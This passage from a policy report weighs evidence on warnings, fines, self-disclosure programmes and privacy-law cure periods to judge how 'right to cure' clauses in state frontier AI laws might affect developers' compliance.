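The 64% estimate warrants caution because it is based on 24 fines by only eight regulators. A state may also start fining mills because a new governor wants strict enforcement, and the mills may then be responding to the governor rather than to the fines. Shimshack and Ward corrected for the possibility that regulators inspect mills they already suspect, but made no similar correction for fines. They argued that fines came on average more than five months after the violation, when a temporary run of bad months had usually ended. They also checked whether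 fined mills had merely begun to hide their pollution, and found that reported compliance was about the same whether or not an inspector was present.

The small size of the fines is perhaps the most surprising part. On purely financial grounds, a major paper mill would not reorganise its operations because a neighbour had paid $48,000. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator as other possible consequences, and a first fine may also lead every mill to think that larger ones could follow. This counts against the simple model in which a $1 million penalty hardly affects a very large developer. If a first penalty in California led every developer to expect more lawsuits and worse publicity, it could affect their behaviour more than its amount suggests.

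But these data make it hard to tell how much the size of a fine matters. The study estimates that a 1% larger fine reduces violations by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would prevent about 7% of them. That estimate compares years with a fine to years without one, as well as large fines to small ones, so it may reveal little about the effect of size alone. Shimshack and Ward also describe a study by Stafford, who found that violations of hazardous-waste rules fell after the government raised the maximum penalty. Her data contained no imposed penalties, so the threat of a larger one may have been enough to reduce violations.

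Regulators impose few fines, which is odd if one small fine works so well. In a later paper, Shimshack and Ward (2018) emphasise that penalties also burden the regulator, which comes under pressure from industry, local communities and politicians. An attorney general considering suing a popular AI company would face the same problem.

### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

The best evidence on enforcement that starts gently and becomes severe comes from American air-pollution regulation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats repeat offenders. The EPA labels some plants "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily until they fix their problems.

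Blundell and colleagues describe a Texan oil refinery that had several minor releases of pollution before a worker closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene. The agency put the refinery on the high-priority list and fined it twice as much for its next small release as it had for similar earlier ones. The refinery stayed on the list until it had made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment. The agency then treated it normally again.

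Escalating fines might work better than uniform ones. Suppose a plant has a fault that costs $80,000 to repair. A uniform system fines it $50,000 when the regulator finds the fault and another $50,000 if the fault is still there a year later. When the plant decides whether to make the repair, it has already lost the first $50,000, and the repair would save only the second. So it leaves the fault alone and pays $100,000 in fines. Under a system that charges nothing at first and $100,000 if the fault is still there a year later, the plant makes the repair and pays no fine.

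Blundell and colleagues studied more than 2.3 million quarterly observations, covering nearly every plant in the most polluting industries over seven years. They used differences in enforcement between regions and industries to estimate how burdensome plants find fines, being on the high-priority list and investing in cleaner equipment. On average, a quarter on the list was as unwelcome to a plant as a $10,900 fine, not counting any fines it actually paid. They suggest that being on the list may harm a plant's reputation and its relations with the surrounding community.

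Blundell and colleagues then simulated a system that fined all violators alike. They estimate that damage from pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping pollution at its current level would require 519% more in fines. In the earlier version, whose figures differ slightly, they found that making the penalties for high-priority violators even steeper would have little effect.

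These percentages come from a simulation, and the agency has never tried the uniform system. The model assumes that the regulator follows a fixed policy and that plants weigh future costs sensibly. The simulation equalised only the fines, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agency also dropped the high-priority label and the extra inspections. The estimates of what a plant would pay to avoid a fine or a place on the list come from the same model, so an error in them would also affect the simulated results.

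Even so, this strongly supports the general shape of responsive regulation, in which regulators are patient first and severe later. It supports a right to cure only if a company that fails to correct the fault or breaks the rules again faces severe consequences. The EPA takes a plant's past violations into account, whereas the Texas clause apparently offers the same 60 days each time. A plant can also go straight onto the high-priority list, as the refinery did after one unauthorised leak. Even for a first violation, the agency bases the fine on the harm and on what the plant gained by breaking the rule, so patience is not guaranteed.

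### Where the experiments and the statistics agree

Experiments and statistical studies both find that a company usually improves after the regulator has dealt with it directly. In a survey cited by Telle, Gray and Shimshack concluded that environmental enforcement substantially reduces later violations at the companies it targets. They worried that strategic behavior by regulators and companies could bias the results, and called for field experiments. Telle's experiment and the Californian one then found improvements too, so the earlier conclusion was not just a result of how regulators choose their targets.

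The improvement seems to fade unless it is renewed. Shollenberger Januzzi & Wolfe found that the Pennsylvanian injury rates generally returned to their old level after two years. Among the paper mills, an inspection had only about a sixth as much effect in the second year as in the first, while a fine had a little under half as much. An enforcer that accepts a cure and closes the case should probably check again within a year or two.

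The studies seem to disagree about how enforcement affects companies that the regulator hasn't dealt with. Norwegian importers ignored a letter about more audits, but American mills changed their behaviour when a neighbour paid a fine. This is probably because the Norwegian companies expected only a warning if they were caught, whereas the American mills had just seen a regulator fine a company. If so, a warning corrects the company that receives it, and a fine also deters others. This remains an inference, because no single study has tested both parts of the claim in one industry, and a letter from a regulator is a weaker signal than a real case against a competitor.

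Tax experiments suggest that announcing audits can work, though weakly. Telle describes a Danish study in which the tax authority told some people that it would audit half or all of them. They reported more income, but the effect was surprisingly small for such a strong threat. In Minnesota, a letter about closer audits led taxpayers with high incomes to report much less tax than similar people who got no letter, so the richest don't necessarily respond most to a threat.

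### How far the results apply to AI developers

The number of mills per regulator makes the paper mills a better comparison than they first appear. The 217 mills came under 23 regulators, about nine each, which may be close to the number of large frontier developers that one attorney general will supervise. Mills under the same regulator watched what happened to one another, and developers would presumably do the same, since their lawyers read filings against rivals.

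But researchers could measure the effect only because they had many such groups and a pollution reading from every mill every month. Suppose an enforcer repeated the Norwegian experiment on ten developers, auditing a random half of them each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 41% to 26%, it would need about 150 yearly results in each group. Collecting them would take about 30 years, even if each developer's results were independent from year to year.

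The harm is also much harder to observe. Factory injuries are common enough to count, so Levine and colleagues could see whether inspections made workers safer. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people may never happen at any developer, whatever the enforcer does, so ten years without one would not show that the law had worked. Researchers would have to count violations instead, and violation counts can be misleading. In an earlier Norwegian study, Telle found that a higher chance of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions. A developer could file every report on time and still release more dangerous models.

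The violations also differ. Shimshack and Ward counted only fines for excess pollution, not those for paperwork and reporting errors, but paperwork and reporting make up most of what the frontier laws require. A company can correct a missing document much more easily than an inadequate treatment plant, so warnings may work better with AI developers than they did with paper mills. However, a right to cure deters such easily corrected faults least.

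Nuclear power is probably the most similar of these industries to frontier AI, because its operators are sophisticated and its accidents are rare but potentially disastrous. Telle notes that Feinstein, in a 1989 study of safety inspections at American nuclear plants, detected no effect on later violations. The study was not an experiment, and inspectors may have visited the plants they trusted least, which would hide a real improvement.

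## Programmes that forgive faults a company reports and corrects

An enforcer can warn or fine a company only after someone has discovered the violation. For decades, two American agencies have tried to get companies to find violations themselves by forgiving some or all of the penalty when a company reports a fault and corrects it. The Environmental Protection Agency's programme has attracted thousands of reports, but most of the ones researchers have examined concern paperwork. This is a serious weakness in a programme meant to reduce pollution, though it matters less for the frontier AI laws, whose duties are mostly paperwork.

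### What the EPA asks for in return

In the 1990s the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that the state would never have known without the audit. Cases like this gave other companies a good reason not to audit themselves.

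The EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which it revised in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). The agency divides a civil penalty into two parts. The first recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, for example by buying a filter two years late. The second, the gravity-based penalty, is the punishment. To escape the second part entirely, a company must meet nine conditions:

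1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, meaning a systematic effort to prevent, detect and correct violations.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it.
4. It did so before the government began an investigation, an outsider complained, a whistleblower reported the violation or an agency was about to find it.
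5. It corrected the violation within 60 days of discovery, certified this in writing and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to take steps to prevent a repeat.
7. It had no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
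9. It cooperated and gave the EPA the information needed to check the other conditions.

A company that meets all the conditions except the first gets a 75% reduction in the gravity-based penalty. The EPA will generally not recommend that prosecutors charge such a company, unless its managers concealed or condoned violations. Individual employees can still face prosecution. The agency can in every case recover what the company gained from the violation, so that a company cannot profit by complying late.

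Hardly any of these conditions depend on what the company was thinking. EPA treats prompt disclosure as evidence of good faith. The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has information that would lead a prudent person to believe that a violation may have occurred. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by saying that its lawyers were still considering whether there had been a violation.

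If a developer released a model on 1 March without the required summary of its risk assessments, and an employee noticed the omission on 10 April, the company would have until 1 May to disclose it and until 9 June to correct it. If the company waited until a whistleblower wrote to the attorney general, it would no longer qualify for any reduction in its penalty. The Texas clause sets no such deadline for disclosure.

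Leniency under the Audit Policy is discretionary, so the EPA may depart from the policy. But the agency publishes the settlements, which lets other companies see what it accepts as a correction. It has strongly opposed state laws that keep companies' audit reports secret or grant immunity to companies that audit themselves.

### Thousands of small confessions

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88% of the users who answered an EPA survey said they would use the policy again. EPA still uses it. In fiscal year 2025, the agency received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. That is about one for every four of the 2,127 civil cases that EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance*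 (2026) lists as concluded.

These totals are a poor guide to how serious the violations were. One EPA newsletter described 600 violations, of which 511 came from the telephone company GTE. GTE had failed to tell state agencies and local fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Pfaff and colleagues suspected that the agency had counted each unreported battery separately, so they compared the EPA's records of disclosed violations from 1994 to 1999 with its ordinary cases. Reporting and record-keeping faults made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of those in ordinary cases.

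The fines support the same conclusion. Before any reduction for disclosure, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's own administrative cases and $527,236 in cases it took to court. Disclosed violations usually carried lower fines even when Pfaff and colleagues compared breaches of the same section of the same law, though two kinds of chemical reporting were exceptions. A paperwork fault can still be dangerous, since firefighters need to know about any acid in a building before they enter it.

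The design of the discount may explain much of this pattern. Pfaff and colleagues show that a company that meets every condition saves money by confessing if the gravity-based share of the fine is larger than the company's chance of escaping detection. Suppose a factory faces a $600,000 fine for excess emissions, of which $200,000 is money it saved by not complying. It pays $200,000 if it confesses and either $600,000 or nothing if it stays silent, so silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of detection is above one in three. A company that failed to file a report might face a $20,000 fine, of which only $1,000 is money saved, so it does better to confess if the chance of detection is above 5%.

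The EPA could get companies to report more serious violations by letting them keep what they gained from breaking the rules, but companies would then have a reason to break the rules for a while and confess just before an inspection. A right to cure already creates a similar incentive.

A similar programme for frontier AI would probably attract the same mixture. A developer that forgot to publish a document has gained almost nothing and would lose little by confessing. But if a developer skipped a test to release a model a month early, confessing under rules like the EPA's could cost it a month's profit.

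### Who confesses, and what they do afterwards

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found that large companies were more likely than small ones to report their own violations. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but whose violations had come to light. Companies mostly used the policy for violations of reporting requirements, and the study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use. It concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage companies to report themselves.

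In 2007, the economist Sarah Stafford concluded instead that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if inspectors visited them often. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Every company in the comparison group of 551 had a known violation, and inspectors presumably found many of those violations. A comparison with such closely watched companies could easily hide the effect of inspections on disclosure.

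Stafford also found that inspectors were less likely to visit a facility after it had disclosed a violation. This saves the agency money if the facility has become more trustworthy. But a company could disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a worse one, a possibility Pfaff and colleagues also raise.

Whether inspectors can safely reduce their scrutiny of a company depends on its record. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, those that committed to police themselves had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators reduced their scrutiny of them. But both effects came from facilities that already had clean records. Among facilities with poor records, Toffel and Short found no such improvement and no significant reduction in scrutiny.

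In the version of their study published in 2011, Toffel and Short also found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after disclosing violations and committing to police themselves. The companies volunteered, so some may have reported violations because they had already decided to improve. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste producers in Michigan, so the benefit may not extend to every industry.

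Encouraging companies to confess may do harm if finding faults is expensive. In laboratory experiments, policies that drew many confessions led to worse environmental quality when participants had to pay to find out whether they were complying. AI developers would be in a similar position under any duty that requires expensive testing.

Continued inspection seems to help companies keep their promises. In *Virtue or Else* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), Short uses data from hundreds of industrial facilities to argue that regulators get better results by watching companies than by warning them. A regulator that inspects a company less because it reported a fault may therefore lose part of the benefit of that report.

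Companies also need to expect a penalty if they stay silent. In December 2025, the EPA's acting head of enforcement told staff to seek the quickest route to compliance and to promote self-reporting (Pritzlaff, 2025, *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*). He kept immediate formal enforcement available for emergencies, blatant or knowing and repeated violations, and companies that withhold information. But staff now need a senior official's approval before they negotiate for an independent audit, and if a company objects to the agency's reading of a rule, they must refer the objection to more senior officials.

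In *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?* (Bogardus, 2025), one employee predicted that the memo would "stop all meaningful cases in their tracks". Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* (2025) were less sure and thought the effect would depend on how the agency applied the memo. The 2025 totals don't show the memo's effect, because the fiscal year ended two months before it came out. If the critics are right, companies could also confess less often. The factory with the $600,000 fine would confess if it expected a 40% chance of detection, but would stay silent if the chance fell to 20%.

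### Confidential reports and second chances in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, relies on similar bargains. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, since few pilots would confess directly to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

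A pilot who files a report within 10 days also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The agency can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no others in the previous five years. It does not waive the penalty if the event involved a crime or accident, or showed the pilot was not competent to fly.

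Many airlines have their own reporting schemes, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

These schemes protect individuals, but companies can use a separate disclosure programme. To qualify, an airline must report an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stop the violation immediately and agree on a lasting correction. The agency then closes the case without a civil penalty.

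In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed under this programme that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure. The programme required the airline to stop the violation at once, but nobody with authority checked that it had, and the airline kept flying the aircraft for days before inspecting them. It then found cracks in several. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress, and the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the local FAA office for being too close to the airline. The FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

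In 2015 the FAA extended its leniency to faults that its own inspectors find. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, an inspector can respond to a simple mistake, a flawed procedure or a lack of skill with advice, training or an agreed change in procedure. The FAA reserves formal enforcement for intentional or reckless conduct, and for people and companies that are unwilling or unable to comply. This is closer to a cure period than the EPA's policy, because a company can benefit without reporting the fault itself. But the inspector decides whether to offer leniency, and no statute sets a waiting period.

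There is little evidence that the Compliance Program makes flying safer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the programme was meeting its goals. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA lacked effective controls for checking whether American Airlines had dealt with the root causes of its maintenance faults. The excellent safety record of US airlines isn't good evidence for the programme, because most of the improvement came before 2015.

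### What happened when Boeing broke its agreement

Boeing's settlement with the Justice Department shows what can happen when a very large company gets leniency on conditions it then fails to meet. In January 2021 the department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

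The two sides signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met its obligations. The company promised to improve its programme for preventing fraud and to report on its progress. It also agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion:

- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million;
- $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines;
- $500 million for the families of those who died.

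Boeing would not have qualified for leniency under the EPA's conditions, because it had not come forward on its own, it was slow to cooperate, and the harm was about as serious as possible. The criminal penalty equalled the estimated amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. In the EPA's terms, the penalty recovered the gain and added no punishment, although compensation made the settlement much more expensive.

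On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years.

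Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, objecting that diversity would be a factor in choosing the monitor and that the court would have only a limited role in supervising one. In May 2025 the department offered Boeing a new agreement without a guilty plea. Boeing would pay the second $243.6 million, spend the $455 million on safety and compliance, add $444.5 million for the families, and hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request. He doubted that this served the public interest but concluded that he had no power to refuse.

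Breaking the agreement was therefore costly for Boeing, but it did not lead to a conviction. The new criminal penalty was less than 0.4% of the company's 2024 revenue. A conviction might have put government contracts at risk for one of the country's largest defence contractors, and any government that depended on an AI developer's models would face a similar difficulty. The condition Boeing broke was also vague. Lawyers can argue for much longer about whether a compliance programme is adequate than about whether a company inspected 46 aircraft.

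A deferred prosecution agreement is much harsher than a right to cure. Prosecutors choose whether to offer one, the company usually admits the facts and pays at the start, and the original charge remains pending for years. A company that cures a violation in Texas does not have to admit or pay anything. If the Justice Department struggled to enforce its agreement with Boeing even with the company's signed confession, a state attorney general may find it even harder to act against an AI developer that sends a false statement of cure.

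### Which tests would work on an AI developer

The EPA's policy and the FAA's programme for companies both require the company to report the violation before the agency learns of it, correct it and take steps to prevent another. Neither programme is meant for deliberate wrongdoing. The Boeing agreement had only the forward-looking conditions, because Boeing had not reported itself.

The table compares the EPA's main tests with the Texas clause and gives the evidence that an enforcer would need from an AI developer.

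| Test | EPA Audit Policy | Texas cure clause | Evidence from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early disclosure | Within 21 days of discovery, before any outside complaint | Not required | Internal messages and test logs |
| Correction | Within 60 days of discovery | Within 60 days of notice | A published document, or records of a completed test |
| No recent repeat | Three years at one facility; five for a pattern across several | Not required | Past notices, cures and penalties |
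| No serious harm | Required | Not required, but a court can impose a higher penalty if it finds the violation uncurable | Incident reports and evidence from users |
| Surrender of the gain | At the EPA's discretion | Not required | An estimate of what the company earned by complying late |

An enforcer could easily check whether and when a developer had published a missing document, but it would be much harder to establish when the company discovered the fault. A factory may discover a fault on the day a laboratory returns a bad water sample. At an AI company, a researcher might see a worrying test result weeks before anyone notices that it contradicts the published risk assessment. A strict rule on the date of discovery might disqualify an honest company because one employee could have made the connection, while a lenient rule would let the company's lawyers choose the date.

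The exclusion for repeat violations would also need rewriting. The EPA applies it mainly to facilities, but AI developers have no real equivalent of a facility. If the rule covered each model separately, a company could skip the same test for every release and call each omission its first. The exclusion should instead count violations of each duty across the whole company, so that a second skipped test is a repeat even if it involves a different model.

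The EPA can estimate what a factory saved by installing a filter a year late, because filters have prices. An enforcer trying to calculate what a developer gained from an early release would have to guess how many customers would otherwise have waited or gone to a rival. Serious harm is difficult to judge too, since people may misuse a model long after the company has corrected the paperwork. The EPA reported in 2000 that it had never refused leniency because of serious harm or imminent danger, so the many disclosures it has received give little guidance on how to apply that test.

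Legislators would also have to reconsider the EPA's rule that a company must find the violation voluntarily. Under that rule, a fault found in one of the yearly audits in Illinois would not qualify for leniency. This is sensible if the aim is to reward extra effort, but it could lead a developer to argue with its auditor about whether a fault exists. A smaller reduction in the penalty for prompt correction might persuade the developer to fix the fault instead.

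## Cure periods in American state privacy laws

State privacy laws gave companies a right to cure years before Texas and Colorado put one in an AI law, and enforcers in California and Connecticut have published some of the results. Most companies that received a notice fixed the problem, which was usually a missing link or an incomplete privacy policy. The main objection to a right to cure is that companies will put off complying until they receive a notice, and these records can't show how many other companies did that.

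The AI laws follow the privacy laws closely. The Texas AI act repeats most of the cure clause in the state's privacy act. Colorado's AI act and Connecticut's privacy act both give a company 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, set an end date for that right, and require a report to legislators. Both kinds of law also often require a company to publish an accurate account of what it does. The biggest difference is that privacy laws cover many ordinary businesses, while the frontier AI laws cover a handful of developers.

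### How a company cures a violation in Texas

Suppose an online shop in Texas sells its customers' browsing data to advertisers and gives customers no way to opt out. On 1 March the attorney general sends the shop a written notice of the provisions it has allegedly broken. The attorney general can't sue before 31 March, and the shop adds an opt-out link on 10 March. The clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure* (2024), also requires the shop to send the attorney general a written statement of its cure, with the same proof and policy changes as under the AI act. Unlike the AI act, it also requires the shop to have told the affected customers whose contact details it has.

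The attorney general then can't sue over the missing link. The maximum penalty is $7,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of the shop's 10,000 customers as a separate violation, the shop would have avoided a penalty of up to $75 million by adding a link and writing a letter. The clause doesn't define a cure, and the shop could argue that it has no duty to recover the data it sold in February.

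California's original rule was even more generous in one respect, because a business was in violation only if it failed to cure the fault within 30 days of a notice (Justia, *2021 California Code*, 2021). On a literal reading, a company that cured in time had never broken the law, so an enforcer would have struggled to treat the same fault a year later as a repeat violation.

### California's record, 2020 to 2022

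The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. It took effect in January 2020, and the attorney general began sending notices that July. A year later, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the companies notified had come into compliance within 30 days. The other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation (Regulatory Oversight, *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress with CCPA Enforcement*, 2021).

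The 75% therefore probably understates the share of companies that cured their violations in time. If 15 of every 100 notified companies still had time left, then 75 of the 85 whose time had run out, or 88%, had cured theirs. By August 2022 Bonta's office had warned more than 100 companies, and he said the "vast majority" had complied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cosmetics giant Sephora settles customer data privacy suit* (2022).

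The office also published 27 examples without naming the companies. Hutnik, Schneider and Wietelman (2021), in *CCPA Update*, note that the companies cured the problem in every case. National Law Review's *California Attorney General Issues Summary of CCPA Enforcement Actions* counted 14 faulty privacy policies and nine problems with opt-out links or processes. Six companies gave people no proper way to make requests about their data.

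Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*, a copy of the examples, shows how the notices worked. An online classified-advertising site added the missing rights to its privacy policy, but the language was so legalistic that the office sent a second notice. The company then rewrote the policy again. An email marketing company persuaded the office that it only handled data on behalf of its customers, then clarified its terms of service. Settling either case by lawsuit would have been slow and expensive. Publishing the examples also let other companies see what the office accepted, although the office chose which ones to publish and may have left out the worst.

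Sephora, the cosmetics retailer, was the first company to pay a public penalty under the act. It let outside companies track visitors to its website, and those companies could build profiles from details such as whether someone had put prenatal vitamins in a shopping basket. The California Attorney General considered this a sale of personal data. Sephora hadn't told customers about it, and it ignored the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that visitors can use to opt out of the sale of their data.

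The attorney general notified Sephora of violations on 25 June 2021. Sephora didn't cure them within 30 days, and in August 2022 it agreed to pay $1.2 million. According to an analysis on JD Supra, it was unclear why Sephora hadn't cured the violations, since other companies had cured theirs. One electronics retailer in the published examples had also used trackers and ignored the browser signal, but it fixed both faults after a notice and paid nothing.

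### Why California ended the mandatory cure

In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which ended the right to cure from 1 January 2023. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in *Proposition 24 Took Away the Only Good Thing in California’s Privacy Legislation* (2020) that companies had already struggled with the first set of rules and would now have to start again with a more burdensome one. This is a good reason to give companies time when the rules change, but not to give them a permanent right to cure.

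Bonta argued against cure periods when he announced the Sephora settlement. He said companies had had more than two years to learn the law, and that their right to avoid liability by curing violations "after they are caught" was about to expire. His argument was that companies need less leniency once they have had time to learn the rules, and that they have little reason to comply earlier if they can wait until someone catches them.

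However, the vote came only four months after enforcement began, so voters can't have been reacting to the cure rate or to Sephora. Connecticut's legislators also set their end date before their privacy act took effect. So the fact that these states ended the right to cure is poor evidence that it failed. It seems more likely that both states meant it to help companies only while the law was new.

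California replaced the right to cure with leniency at the regulator's discretion. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data Privacy FAQs*, the state's new privacy agency can decline to investigate a complaint or give a company time to cure. It may consider whether the company meant to break the law and whether it tried to fix the fault before the agency contacted it. A company that starts repairs early therefore has an advantage over one that waits for a notice, which it did not have under the old rule.

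### Connecticut's record, 2023 to 2025

Connecticut's privacy act took effect in July 2023, with a 60-day right to cure that lasted until the end of 2024. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) lists more than a dozen cure notices in the first six months. Ten concerned privacy policies. Some policies didn't mention consumers' rights under the act, some had broken links, and some implied that people would normally have to pay to make a request.

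The other notices raised harder issues. One went to a grocery store that used biometric software to detect shoplifters, and another to an anonymous messaging app for teenagers. A third went to a cremation company after someone who had just finished chemotherapy received its advertisement in the mail. The office eventually found that the mailing list used only names, ages and zip codes, but the notice still led the company to disclose where it got its data. A data analytics firm involved in the mailing also agreed to stop using sensitive data about Connecticut residents in marketing campaigns.

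The Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) says that the office had sent over two dozen notices about privacy policies alone by April 2025. Nearly all the companies had taken steps to comply, and the office thought most had acted in good faith. In the first six months, some had improved their policies more than the notices required. One company believed it was still too small to be covered by the act, but made the changes anyway because it hoped to grow.

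The law required the office to tell legislators how many violations companies had cured. In February 2024 the office reported that the number was "difficult to say with certainty", because every notice had led to further correspondence and several companies had only partly fixed the problem. Colorado's legislators will receive similar reports on the AI act from 2028, and those figures may be just as uncertain.

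This follow-up also takes staff time. Connecticut's six full-time privacy lawyers were also reviewing about 1,800 data breach reports a year. A cure is presumably still cheaper for the state than a lawsuit, but it saves less than the theory of warnings implies if officials have to check each repair several times.

Regulators have to check that companies have made the fixes they claim, as the case of the one company that paid a penalty shows. TicketNetwork, which sells event tickets, had a largely unreadable privacy notice that left out consumer rights, and its request forms didn't work. The Connecticut Attorney General's office gave it until 8 January 2024 to fix these faults. According to the office, TicketNetwork was the only company that repeatedly claimed to have fixed its faults when it hadn't. It finished the repairs in December 2024 and paid the state $85,000, or about $250 for each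 day it was late.

Anyone who visited TicketNetwork's website could have seen that its claim was false. An AI developer that falsely claimed to have run a missing safety test would be much harder to catch.

The Connecticut office never asked legislators to extend the right to cure. Its 2024 and 2025 reports recommended many other changes, such as covering more companies and giving minors more protection. The office seems to have found cure notices useful at first without wanting to be permanently required to send them.

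### After the right ended, and where it continues

Virginia and Texas have kept their rights to cure. The table compares their rules with those of California and Connecticut. NAI's *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws* lists the rules in other states, including Colorado, whose privacy act also had a temporary right to cure.

| State | Right to cure | End date | Maximum penalty per violation |
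|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days | 1 January 2023 | $2,500, or $7,500 if intentional |
| Connecticut | 60 days, if the attorney general thought a cure was possible | 31 December 2024 | $5,000 if wilful |
| Texas | 30 days | None | $7,500 |
| Virginia | 30 days | None | $7,500 |

In California, companies began to pay for faults that they could once have cured without a penalty. One of the 27 early examples involved a mobile game company that sold players' data without letting them opt out. It removed the advertising software involved after receiving a notice and paid no penalty. In November 2025 another mobile game company, Jam City, agreed to pay $1.4 million over allegations that it had offered no way to opt out, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $1.4 Million Settlement with Mobile App Gaming Company* (2025). *Lessons Learned 3 Years After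 First CCPA Enforcement Action* (Andres, 2025) describes a steady stream of such cases across industries since the one against Sephora.

Connecticut and California responded differently to cookie banners that made it easier to accept tracking than to refuse it. In autumn 2024, while its law still gave companies a right to cure, Connecticut sent cure notices to companies with such banners. In March 2025, California's privacy agency issued a consent order against Honda, whose cookie tool took one click to accept everything and at least two to opt out.

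Enforcers still sent letters after the right to cure ended. The Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) describes letters that Connecticut, California and Colorado sent in August 2025 to companies that appeared to ignore the browser opt-out signal, asking them to comply immediately. The only settlement under the privacy act in that report, with TicketNetwork, punished a failure to cure during the old cure period. So in its first year without a right to cure, Connecticut did not rush to penalise first-time violators. The office no longer had to give companies a chance to cure, but it often still wrote to them first.

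The Texas attorney general has sued large companies even though the state still gives companies a right to cure violations. George and Newman report in *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy, Technology* that the office received hundreds of complaints in the first two months after the privacy act took effect in July 2024, and soon began discussing cures with many companies. In January 2025 it filed its first lawsuit under the act, alleging that the insurer Allstate had collected drivers' data through other companies' phone apps without telling the drivers or asking their consent. Allstate contested the claims.

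The office had made similar allegations against General Motors in August 2024, but under the state's older law on deceptive trade practices. The privacy act had taken effect only a month earlier, and most of the conduct presumably came before it. The case also shows that a right to cure protects a company only from claims under the law that contains it. The state's largest privacy settlement up to then, $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024, came from a facial-recognition lawsuit under a 2009 biometric law and the deceptive-practices law. A developer that cured a violation of the Texas AI act could still face a claim that it had deceived its customers.

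Virginia's permanent right to cure makes its penalty record hard to interpret. A company that fixes its violation after receiving a notice pays no penalty, so a lack of penalties could mean that every notified company fixed its violation, or that the attorney general sent hardly any notices.

### What a high cure rate leaves out

A cure rate measures how companies respond to a notice. Suppose 1,000 companies are breaking a privacy law, and the attorney general notifies 100 of them. If 90 fix their violations, the cure rate is 90%, but 910 companies are still breaking the law. The rate would be the same whether the 900 companies that weren't notified had never heard of the law or had decided to wait for a notice before complying.

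In Connecticut, some companies seem to have done nothing about the state's privacy law until they heard from the attorney general. In April 2025, well after the law took effect, the attorney general's office was still finding privacy notices with obvious faults, including some notices that companies hadn't updated for years. The office reviewed companies' notices at least twice more after that.

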